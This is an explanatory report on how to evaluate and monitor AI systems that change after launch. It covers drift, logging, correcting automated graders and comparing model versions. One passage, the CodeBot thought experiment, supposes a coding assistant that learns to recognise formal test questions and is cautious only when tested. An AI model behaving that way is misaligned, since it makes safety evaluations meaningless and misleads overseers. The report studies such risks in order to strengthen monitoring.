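# Evaluating AI systems that adapt to their users after launch

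## How AI systems change after launch and what a launch test can show

Developers usually test an AI system before they release it, and buyers and regulators then rely on the result. That works as long as the system stays the same, but some change after release. A tutoring program revises its estimate of each pupil after every answer. A chat assistant stores notes about the person using it, and some companies retrain coding models on the suggestions that programmers accept. Evaluating these systems means measuring accuracy, quality and fairness while the systems, their users and the available test data all change.

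Much of the vocabulary comes from medical regulation. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical software before sale, published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use, such as a fixed lookup table. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. The FDA put the two at the ends of a spectrum and divided adaptation into two stages: learning, when new cases alter what the algorithm would do, and updating, when the altered version reaches users. If a system learns every day but updates once a month, it has only twelve versions a year, and testers can check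 each one before release.

It helps to distinguish adaptive systems from continually learning ones, although a later FDA glossary treats "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning. An adaptive system is any system whose behaviour changes after launch because of its interactions with users, whether the change is in stored data, a decision rule or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). A continually learning system, in the narrower sense, keeps updating its weights from live use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to update language models, uses a broader definition of continual learning that includes changes to the text given to the model and to its external memory.

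### Where a mathematics tutor can change

A program that teaches fractions to eleven-year-olds might keep a record of each pupil, use a rule to pick the next question, and use a language model to write the hints.

The record changes with every answer. Suppose it holds a learner model, a running estimate of what the pupil knows, and calculates it by Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that dates from the 1990s. The tutor starts with a 30% probability that the pupil has mastered adding fractions. Pupils who have mastered the skill still slip on 10% of questions, pupils who haven't guess right on 20%, and each question teaches the skill to 10% of those who lack it. After one right answer the probability becomes

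0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.66,

and the learning step lifts it to 0.69. A second right answer takes it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. The formula has stayed the same throughout, yet the pupil gets a different question on Thursday than the same answer would have brought on Monday.

That tutor is locked if the record counts as an input, because the software is a fixed function of the question and the record. If the record counts as part of the system, the system changes daily. Treating the record as part of the system is safer for testing, because the pupil always uses the software and the record together. A "version" here therefore means the full state that produced an output: weights, prompts, tools, decision rules and any stored memory or user profile.

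The rule that picks the next question can change separately. With a mastery threshold of 0.95, the pupil above needs three right answers to move on. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.90 because pupils are getting bored, the pupil needs only two. Some systems tune such thresholds automatically from usage data, so the same change can happen without anyone deciding to make it.

The model's weights can also change. If the company retrains the hint-writing model each month on hints that pupils rated helpful, every pupil gets the new behaviour at the same time. The retrained model may write better hints on fractions but worse ones on decimals, and nobody can see that by inspecting the weights.

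Last, the pupils change while the software stays exactly the same. They discover that pressing the hint button three times reveals the answer. A new school district signs up, with younger children and a different curriculum.

### What the launch result covers

The claim that a tutor predicts pupils' answers with 90% accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies the version tested, the population of pupils, and the period of the test. The result may not hold after a change in any of these.

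| Where the change occurs | Example in the tutor | What expires |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's record | Mastery estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.98 | The version, for that pupil |
| Decision rule | Threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 | The version, for everyone under the rule |
| Model weights | Monthly retraining on rated hints | The version, for everyone |
| New users | A district with younger pupils joins | The population |
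| Existing users | Pupils learn to extract answers from hints | The period |

The record is the mildest case. Before launch, testers can simulate pupils with hundreds of different records and check how the fixed software handles each. They can't do the same for future weights, which depend on data that doesn't exist yet. The last two rows have names in medicine. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes "setting drift", which occurs when a model is used in a place unlike the one that supplied its training data, from "temporal drift", which occurs as time passes.

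A locked system can therefore also fail a test it once passed, and tutoring data give a good measure of how badly. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used records from an online learning platform for the five school years from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year. They trained models on one year, then tested them on that year and later ones without retraining. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

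Every model's score fell as it aged. Bayesian knowledge tracing lost about 0.03 over four years, while an attention-based neural network that took individual exercises as input lost about 0.17. The network was the best model in its own year, scoring roughly 0.92 against 0.84 for Bayesian knowledge tracing, but the simpler method overtakes it after about two years on the paper's fitted trend lines. A school that chose a model by the launch test and used it for four years would have picked the wrong one.

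It is unclear how much of this reflects a change in how pupils learn. The platform had 437,500 pupils in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and about 51,000 in 2023–24, so the later pupils may simply have differed from the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a loss but does not explain it.

A launch test is still useful after the version it measured is gone, because its results give later versions a baseline. If a retrained tutor answers 86% of a fixed question set correctly in March, that score is hard to interpret without knowing that the launch version got 90%. It is better still to keep a working copy of the launch version, because both versions can then be tested on new questions in March and the comparison no longer depends on an old test set. The launch score and the pass mark also give later versions a standard to meet that the company set before it had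 a new version to defend.

Launch testing also catches common severe failures before any pupil meets them, but it can miss rare ones. If testers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no harmful hint, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for the version tested is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of sessions). At 100,000 sessions a week, the system could still give up to 300 harmful hints a week without exceeding that rate.

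### Three kinds of drift, and feedback loops

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's behaviour. Statisticians classify changes in the data by which probability has changed, writing X for the inputs and Y for the correct answers or outcomes.

**Input drift**, or covariate shift, is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given an input, stays the same. Suppose the tutor marks 95% of whole-number answers correctly and 70% of fraction answers. If whole numbers make up 80% of the work, overall accuracy is 90%. If fractions make up 60% of the work in a new term, accuracy falls to 80%, although neither the marking software nor the mathematics has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) states that a classifier can do worse under input drift unless it already makes the best possible prediction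 for every input, which few real models do.

**Outcome drift**, which the literature calls label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each outcome, while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(Y|X), the relation a model has learned, can change when P(Y) does. The standard example is a pandemic, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that the probability of disease given a patient's symptoms can rise during one. Suppose a cough appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. When 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with a cough has a 14% chance of having it. When 20% have it, the chance is 67%, even though the cough is as common among the sick as before. A model that learned the 14% figure now greatly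 underestimates the risk.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X) while the inputs look the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes a chest X-ray with patchy cloudiness that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A monitor that checks only the images would find nothing unusual. This is usually the hardest kind of drift to adapt to, because the relationship the model learned between inputs and labels has changed, and only new correct labels show how.

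In real systems, the three kinds of change occur together. On the platform that Lee and colleagues studied, the share of right answers fell every year, from 72.8% to 66.0%, which looks like outcome drift, but the pupils were changing as well. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict risk from wearable glucose sensors. A new sensor can alter the readings, and changes in users' habits and bodies can alter the risk that a given reading indicates.

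A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data that people later use to train or judge it. Unlike the changes described above, it requires the system to influence its surroundings. If the tutor wrongly records that a pupil has mastered fractions, it stops setting questions on them and never collects the wrong answers that would expose the mistake. Its measured accuracy may even rise. Software agents that act on a user's behalf produce a related effect. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives the example of an agent working inside a web application, where whatever one step leaves behind becomes part of the next task. The term can also describe a desirable process. The FDA glossary applies it to a treatment recommender that adjusts to each patient's response.

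### The Oxford argument about expiring evaluations

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) makes the strongest claim about launch tests. It starts from the usual sequence for large language models, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. People overlook the freezing step, which keeps the weights fixed while users talk to the model. A government institute therefore tests the same model that ships, and its report remains valid until the next release.

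The essay then gives the example of a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. At launch, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Six months later, it may have learned a good deal about exploiting software from conversations with legitimate security researchers. It may refuse less often, because users who push back usually turn out to be honest professionals and the model learns that giving way satisfies them. Or it may have learned to recognize the style of formal test questions and become more cautious only when answering them. The launch report is then no longer accurate, even though no one attacked the model. Continuous testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests.

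The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes changes to a model's weights from memory. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, its weights don't change, and if a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it. Engineers have no reliable way to remove harmful patterns once they are in the weights.

That distinction is mostly right about how to repair a system, though it overlooks that a company that kept an earlier copy of the weights can restore it, losing everything learned since. It is a weaker guide to which tests expire, because a stored note also changes what the user gets. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows this in its test of GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions but not its weights. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% while GEPA worked on them, then fell nearly all the way back once it moved on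 to biology.

CodeBot is also a thought experiment. It shows that a certificate can't guarantee how future versions will behave. The essay says an evaluation has a "half-life" but doesn't estimate it, and the half-life could be long if updates are small. Its proposed remedies include detailed logs of what a model learned and "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation once a model moved too far from its tested state. It is hard to choose what the bounds should measure, since a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

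### Which products adapt now

The essay described continual learning at scale as "pretty far by AI timelines" for the most advanced models. That still looks right for the weights of general chatbots. *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 Google Research paper that proposes a way for language models to absorb new facts after release, described deployed models as "largely static".

AI products already commonly adapt to their users without retraining. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. In the tutor example, this corresponds to changing the record. Some products also retrain their models on live use. The code editor Cursor, for example, frequently updates its models based on users' reactions to their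 output.

The founders of Engram, a startup that launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights and foresee everyone having a model that is "always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an investor's page. The products haven't reached that stage. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes work in development with the note-taking company Notion and the legal software company Harvey, and a pilot involving Microsoft 365. One of Engram's technical foundations, a method named Cartridges, trains a small component on a set of documents and attaches it to a model that stays frozen, so it doesn't fit neatly into either memory or weight updates. An evaluator can detach that component and test the model with and without it, which isn't possible when an update has spread through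 all the weights.

Medicine has been slower to adopt AI that changes after launch. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market were locked, as the FDA issued final guidance on how manufacturers could propose certain changes in advance.

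## Planning the records and scoring live use

A company that wants to know in March whether its fractions tutor still works has to prepare before launch, because it can't go back and save a pupil's record as it stood in October or measure how pupils did before they had the tutor. It can grade hints or survey teachers at any time.

### What to settle before launch

The plan starts by naming the outcome of interest. For the tutor, that might be whether pupils can add fractions on an unaided test six weeks after practising. The company will also want proxy metrics, such as the share of right answers inside the tutor or the share of hints that pupils rate helpful, because it can collect these daily at almost no cost. A proxy is useful only while it tracks the outcome, and the company can check that only by measuring both on the same pupils. Suppose right answers rise from 70% to 80% over a year.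 Without the unaided test, the company can't tell whether the pupils learned more or the tutor set easier questions. Naming the outcome in advance also keeps the team from picking, at the end of the year, whichever measure happened to improve.

The launch score alone makes a poor baseline. Scores vary from week to week even when the software stays the same, so the company needs several weeks of results from the unchanged system to learn how much variation is normal. It also needs results from similar pupils without the tutor, which it can collect only while some classes don't have it.

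An alarm threshold sets how far a score may fall before someone must act. Suppose people grade 400 randomly chosen tutoring sessions each week, and 90% pass during the baseline weeks. An alarm set at 87% would go off about once a year by chance. It would catch a real fall to 85% in most weeks, but a fall to 88% in only about one week in four. A team that sets the threshold after scores have started to fall will be tempted to put it just below the latest score.

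The plan must also set how often someone checks the scores, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests what it calls the industry default, re-running an ordinary significance test on a rolling window of scores each time a new score arrives. On one dataset, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and on another in 67%.

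Last, the reference copy, a working copy of the launch version, has to include its prompts, tools and decision rules as well as its weights. If the hints come from another company's model, the supplier may alter or retire it. The best substitute is then a stored set of the launch version's answers to a fixed list of questions. People can re-grade those answers later, but they can't ask the launch version new questions.

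### What each log entry needs

Each row of the log describes one decision by the system. For a single question set by the tutor, it might look like this.

| Field | Example | What nobody can work out later without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hint model of 3 March, prompt 14, mastery threshold 0.95 | Which release a fall in quality began with |
| Memory state | Mastery of adding fractions: 0.69 | Whether the tutor chose badly or chose sensibly from a wrong record |
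| Action | Question 212, chosen from five candidates | What the pupil saw, and what else was possible |
| Propensity | 0.20 | How a different rule would have done with the same pupils |
| Later outcome | Right on the unaided test, 17 April | Whether the practice worked |

A database normally keeps only the current memory state, so a record of 0.98 today doesn't show that the tutor chose Thursday's question using an estimate of 0.69. An analyst with every answer and the old settings could recalculate the 0.69, because Bayesian knowledge tracing is a fixed formula. A chat assistant's notes about its user are harder to recover. A language model wrote them and might write something different on a second run, so the company needs dated copies of the notes.

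The system has to record the propensity when it makes each choice. Analysts use it to estimate from the log how another decision rule would have performed. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to recompute such probabilities afterwards for whole chatbot replies. As one test, they used a copy of the model that had produced the log, so the old and new probabilities should have matched. They differed so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the nominal one.

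The later outcome, the pupil's test result, arrives weeks after the rest of the row, so the row also needs a code that links it to that result. If the company deletes the code to save space or protect privacy, it can no longer match the row to the result.

### Scoring cases that have no answer key

The tutor can mark an answer to 3/4 + 1/8 immediately. It takes longer to find out whether a hint helped or whether a chatbot gave sound advice about a rash, and sometimes no one finds out.

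Delayed outcomes are the closest to what the company cares about, but they favour recent versions, whose problems have had less time to appear. Suppose 10% of the suggestions that programmers accept from a coding model contain a bug, and half of these bugs come to light within a month and the rest within a year. At the end of the year, the January version has a recorded defect rate of 10% and the version released at the end of November has 5%, though the two are equally bad. Comparing versions at the same age removes this bias. Outcomes are also missing more often for some users than for others, because the pupils who give up on the tutor may be the ones who skip the test. In health care, another organisation may hold the results. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google staff, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) want monitoring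 to extend to patients' health outcomes eventually, but warn that separate data stores and privacy rules may limit it.

An audit sample produces results within days. The company picks live cases at random and people grade them, so neither the user's mood nor the system's confidence affects which cases they grade. The graders can still be wrong, particularly about what a user needed, and a few hundred cases provide little evidence about rare failures or small groups. The result also depends on whether the company samples conversations or users. If a tenth of users have half the conversations, and the assistant does well in 95% of theirs and 85% of everyone else's, then 90% of conversations go well, but the average user's success rate is 86%.

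Netflix runs a large audit of this kind. It has tested using a language model to write short explanations of why it recommends a title, with automated graders deciding which ones members see. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people rated about 300 explanations a week, with at least three raters for each. The sample included explanations that the automated graders had rejected, which no member saw, and extra cases from new titles, where problems were most likely.

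Sampling extra cases from risky areas helps analysts find problems sooner, but it distorts the overall pass rate unless they weight the results to match each area's share of live use. For example, if new titles account for 10% of explanations but half the sample, and their explanations pass 80% of the time compared with 95% for older titles, the sample's raw pass rate is 87.5%, while the true rate is 93.5%. The Netflix raters also noticed faults that no score had captured. Some explanations met every criterion but still read oddly. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural settings.

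User ratings are the cheapest data to collect and the most misleading. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 9,000 of them. If 1% of satisfied users and 9% of dissatisfied users click a rating button, the log will hold 90 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down, or 50% approval. An assistant that satisfied the user in only 5,000 conversations would produce the same counts if 1.8% of both groups clicked. Evaluators need outside information about who clicks to tell the two assistants apart.

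Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this bias on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. As they varied the strength of the bias, the raw average rating was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. One standard correction is to group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. This works only if, within a topic, whether a user rates a conversation doesn't depend on its quality, which seems unlikely.

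Morandi and Viswanathan did better by adding rough assumptions about how often each kind of user clicks, which cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. The example above suggests that a company can't get these assumptions from its own rating data, though Morandi and Viswanathan argue that it can. The counts alone don't show how much more likely unhappy users are to click, but a small audit sample would. Even an error of 4 points is too large for a company that wants to notice a fall from 90% to 87%.

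The way a company asks for ratings affects the ratings it gets. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones, and that asking users directly prompts some to respond and annoys others. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) reviews research in which emailed requests brought in reviews from customers with middling experiences and made ratings less extreme. A company that replaces a feedback button with a pop-up may therefore see its average rating change even if quality stays the same.

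Written comments also need careful interpretation. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a software survey in which many people who rated the tutorials highly still left a negative comment, probably because they hoped someone would fix the fault they had found. Ratings and complaints help find faults, but Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints alone are unlikely to be enough for monitoring health AI. A pupil may also give the top rating to a hint that gives away the answer, which becomes a bigger problem if the company trains on ratings.

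Automated graders can score every conversation, so they avoid the problem of who responds. They are usually language models that score another system's output against written criteria, and they have biases of their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants and a language model. The model graded its own feedback higher than human raters did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. Other graders' scores change with the wording of their instructions or the order in which answers appear. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines nevertheless treat the grader's output as the truth or apply rough fixes.

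### Correcting an automated grader

A modest number of human grades can remove most of this bias. Suppose people grade 400 randomly chosen conversations with a chat assistant, and 90% pass. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 2.9 points. An automated grader then scores 10,000 other conversations and passes 94% of them. It also scores the same 400 that people graded, and passes 94% of those. It wrongly passes 5% of the 400 and wrongly fails 1%, so it overstates the pass rate by 4 points. Subtracting 4 from the 94% it gave the large set leaves 90%.

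This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula. Write f for the automated grade and y for the human one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with n conversations graded by people and N graded only by the machine:

corrected pass rate = (average of f over the N) − (average of f − y over the n)

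margin = 1.96 × √( variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N )

In the example, f − y is +1 in 5% of cases, −1 in 1% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The variance of f is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. The margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.0584 / 400 + 0.0564 / 10,000) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 points. To get the same margin from human grades alone, the company would need about 590 of them, so the automated grader has saved it about 190. In the six scientific applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested, which ranged from counting spiral galaxies to measuring deforestation, the saving in expert labels ran from about 15% to 60%. The idea is older than AI graders. Survey statisticians know the same calculation as the difference estimator.

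Scoring more conversations automatically would hardly help. Even with a million, the margin would stay at about 2.4 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human grades. Without the correction, the company would report 94%, give or take half a point, a range that excludes the right answer. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals calculated from raw grader scores contained the reference value in none of 50 runs.

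The grader in the example agrees with people on 94% of the 400 conversations, but it passed 20 of the 40 that people failed. A company can use this grader to estimate an average, though as a filter it would let half of the bad answers through.

With a worse grader, the correction can make the result less precise. A grader that wrongly passes 6% of conversations and wrongly fails another 6% gets the average right, but using it would widen the margin from 2.9 points to 3.4. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a weighted version that avoids this. It multiplies the automated grades by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 0 uses the human grades alone, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With a well-chosen weight, the result is never less precise than the human grades alone.

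In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.75, which reduces the margin only from 2.4 points to 2.3. Tuning the weight matters more for weak graders. In simulations with graders that were right 60% to 80% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the standard ones.

### When the correction goes stale

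The basic method assumes that the conversations graded by people and those graded only by the machine come from the same population. Random selection within a single week satisfies this assumption. The method becomes unreliable when a company measures the 4-point error in January and keeps subtracting it in later months.

The grader's error can change even if it passes good and bad conversations at the same rates as before. The grader in the example passes half of all bad conversations and about 99% of good ones. If the assistant deteriorates and only 80% of its conversations are good, the grader will still pass 89%. Subtracting January's 4 points gives 85%, so the dashboard shows only half of the decline. A fresh human sample would show that the correction should now be about 9 points. An old correction will understate a decline in this way whenever the grader is too lenient with failures.

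A new version of the assistant can also make different kinds of mistake. Using 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, Landesberg and Narayan learned a correction from one model's grader scores to reference scores, then applied it to other versions answering the same prompts. The correction worked for a copy of the model, a stronger model and a version with different instructions, but it overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful version by 0.31. A small fresh sample from each version was enough to reveal this failure. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction would track human judgement. A correction that fits one version better than another can also reverse their ranking, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one.

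The grader itself may change, often without notice, if it runs on another company's servers. Li proposes having the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-graded "anchor" cases. The assistant can't affect these cases, so if their scores change, the grader has changed. In one test, replacing one Google model with another as grader shifted average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five live cases, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every twenty live cases, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Anchors can't show whether people's idea of a good answer has changed, so someone has to re-grade the anchors occasionally.

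Netflix compares its graders with people every week. Kong and colleagues score each grader and each human rater against the raters' majority verdict, and raise an alert if the grader falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. They also apply the rule separately to new titles. The rule sensibly allows for hard cases, but in a week when the raters disagree unusually often, a grader can also decline further before it triggers an alert. The rule raised no alerts during a five-week test, so nobody yet knows how well it works when a grader drifts.

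The safest practice for an adaptive system is to draw a new human sample for every released version and every change of grader, and to keep sampling in between because users change too. Statisticians are adapting prediction-powered methods to continuous monitoring. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), questions became harder partway through a stream. A monitor that combined a few human labels with a model's judgements shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate models shortened it further.

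### What practitioners told NIST

Companies have no standard plan to copy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on current practice in March 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops for it in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216.

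The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent
- human factors: whether outputs are good and the system is transparent to people
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes what the report calls human flourishing

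Under functionality, the report lists baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning an area that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted agreement on which deviations should trigger a review. One was unsure what should happen after someone detects an anomaly. The report lists the lack of good reference answers as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle, because correct labels are often late, expensive or unobtainable. Without them, evaluators may have no reliable way to decide whether an output is right.

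Under human factors, the report finds too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. It uses "feedback loops" broadly, to include how customers' comments reach later training. Participants also asked how to document changes in people's behaviour as they use a system, as with the pupils who learn to get answers from the hint button.

The report collects what participants and authors said but doesn't measure how many companies lack a baseline, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how common each failing is. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

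### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to evaluate the tutor also records a child's mistakes at length. For a chat assistant, the memory state may include the user's illnesses, debts and relatives' names. Removing names isn't always enough, because times and other details in a log can still identify someone. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this conflict between evaluation and privacy but didn't resolve it.

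Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose monitoring that keeps no user profiles and doesn't track individuals between sessions. Analysts would see only aggregate signals, such as a sudden jump in output or the same text structure appearing in unrelated work. The design is conceptual and untested. It could show that a tutor had started repeating itself, but it couldn't link a student's practice in October to a test in December or show that an assistant's memory of a particular user had gone wrong, because both require following one person over time.

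A company that needs those answers can still limit what it holds. It can replace names with codes and store the key separately, keep full memory states only for cases in the audit sample, and delete them once the outcome is known. Asking users for consent is fairer to them but weakens the audit, since people with the most sensitive conversations may be the most likely to refuse. The company can at least compare those who agree with the rest on non-sensitive measures, such as conversation length.

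Most of the cost is human time. At the prices in Li's study, a strong automated grader costs about $0.0016 for a short case, or $16 for 10,000. If a person needs five minutes for each conversation, 400 conversations take 33 hours. Netflix's weekly sample requires at least 900 separate human judgements, while the whole automated pipeline, including writing the explanations, costs a few thousand dollars a week to run. Companies can save money on automated grading too, but Li's cheapest set-up, which cost 21% as much as applying the strong grader to everything, missed most of the real falls in quality. The version that worked well cost about 64% as much.

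How often a company updates its system also affects the cost of grading, because grades from different versions don't measure the same thing. If the company releases one version a month and collects 100 human grades a week, each version gets about 400 grades and the 2.9-point margin. Weekly releases would reduce that to 100 grades per version and widen the margin to 5.9 points, and the company would have to pay for four times as much grading to get back to 2.9.

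## Comparing each new version with earlier ones

Suppose an AI fractions tutor scores 80% in March and 78% in April, after an update. The update may have made the tutor worse, or the pupils may have moved on to harder work, on which the old version would have scored even lower. A rise is just as ambiguous, because the new version may have been given easier cases. An alarm on live data can detect a change in the score but can't identify the cause. To find the cause, someone has to run the old version on the new cases.

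### Learning, potential and retention

Five researchers at the FDA, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, turned this idea into three measures. Write S(model | data) for a model's score on a test set, using whatever measure suits the task. The first two measures are

learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

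Learning is what the update gained on current cases. Potential is what the old model lost by moving to the new data, which is the loss an update could try to win back. It is negative if the new data are easier. When potential is subtracted from learning, the score of the old model on the new data cancels out:

learning − potential = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | old data) = change in score

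Here is the tutor again, with the old version tested on both months' data.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New model | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Learning is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08, potential is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and the change in score is −0.02. A team that saw only the fall from 0.80 to 0.78 might withdraw an update that had helped. A team could also credit an update for a gain it didn't cause. In one of the paper's toy examples, a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although learning is zero, because the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data.

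The remaining cell, 0.76, is for retention, which measures how well the new model does on earlier data. With several earlier test sets, retention is a weighted average of the new model's scores on them:

retention = sum of (weight × S(new model | earlier data)), with weights proportional to e^(−0.5t)

Here t is 0 for the most recent earlier set, 1 for the one before it, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. With only one earlier set, the tutor's retention is 0.76. The old version scored 0.80 on the same cases, so the update lowered the score on March's material by four points. This drop matters if pupils still do that kind of work.

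With three earlier sets, the weights are about 51%, 31% and 19%. After twelve updates, the launch data carry less than 0.2% of the total weight, so retention is a poor way to detect slow decline since launch. Burgon and colleagues note that users can change the decay rate of 0.5 to suit how quickly their data go out of date.

Learning is usually easier to measure precisely than potential, because it compares two models on the same cases, while potential compares two different samples. If each score in the table is a pass rate on 400 cases, the 95% margin of error for potential is about 6 points. For learning, it is about 4 points if exactly one of the two models is right on 16% of the cases.

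### Three experiments with chest X-rays

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that classifies chest X-rays as showing disease or not. They created population shifts by changing the mix of patients from two image collections and two types of X-ray equipment. Each experiment consisted of a first model and four updates, with 1,050 training patients and 300 test patients at each of these five steps. They ran each experiment 25 times and scored the models by AUC.

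In the first experiment, a new population gradually replaced the old one. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared. Learning followed potential closely, so both the score and retention stayed fairly level.

The second experiment used the same data, but the researchers froze all but the model's last layer after launch. The change in score is learning minus potential, and learning never reached potential, so the score fell gradually. Retention stayed fairly stable, so the model had learned too little about the new patients rather than forgotten the old ones. A team facing this decline should let the model change more, but if the cause were forgetting, the team should let it change less.

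The third experiment used data from three populations in turn. Potential and learning jumped at the first and third updates, when new populations arrived, and dipped at the second and fourth. The model scored best at the second update, when potential was lowest, which the researchers attributed more to easier data than to a better model. At the third update, the score slipped while retention rose.

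These shifts were simpler than those a real hospital might face. The researchers knew when each population arrived, and they kept the share of patients with the disease at half throughout, which rules out outcome drift. Each step's data also included some of the previous step's, which probably helped retention. In a hospital, a new scanner, sicker patients and a change in labelling habits might all come in the same month, and potential would combine their effects in one number. That number measures only how much harder the new data are for the old model, so someone still has to find the cause.

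### Cases that were right and are now wrong

Learning is an average, so gains can hide losses. Suppose two versions of the tutor mark the same 1,000 answers.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both versions are right 90% of the time, so learning is zero. Yet the new version gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right, or 4.4% of the old version's successes. Researchers call these negative flips. They can do more harm than errors the old version already made, because a teacher may have stopped checking the tutor on those questions. To count them, the company has to run both versions on the same cases and keep the result for each case, because two averages don't show which answers changed.

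People need to grade only the 80 answers, out of 1,000, on which the two versions disagree. If both versions give the same mark, they are both right or both wrong, so there is no flip. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact in a testing method that runs both models on live cases and asks for human labels only where they differ. In trials on 785 pairs of models, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels, because the models disagreed too rarely for accuracy to have fallen by more than the tolerance. Where labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything.

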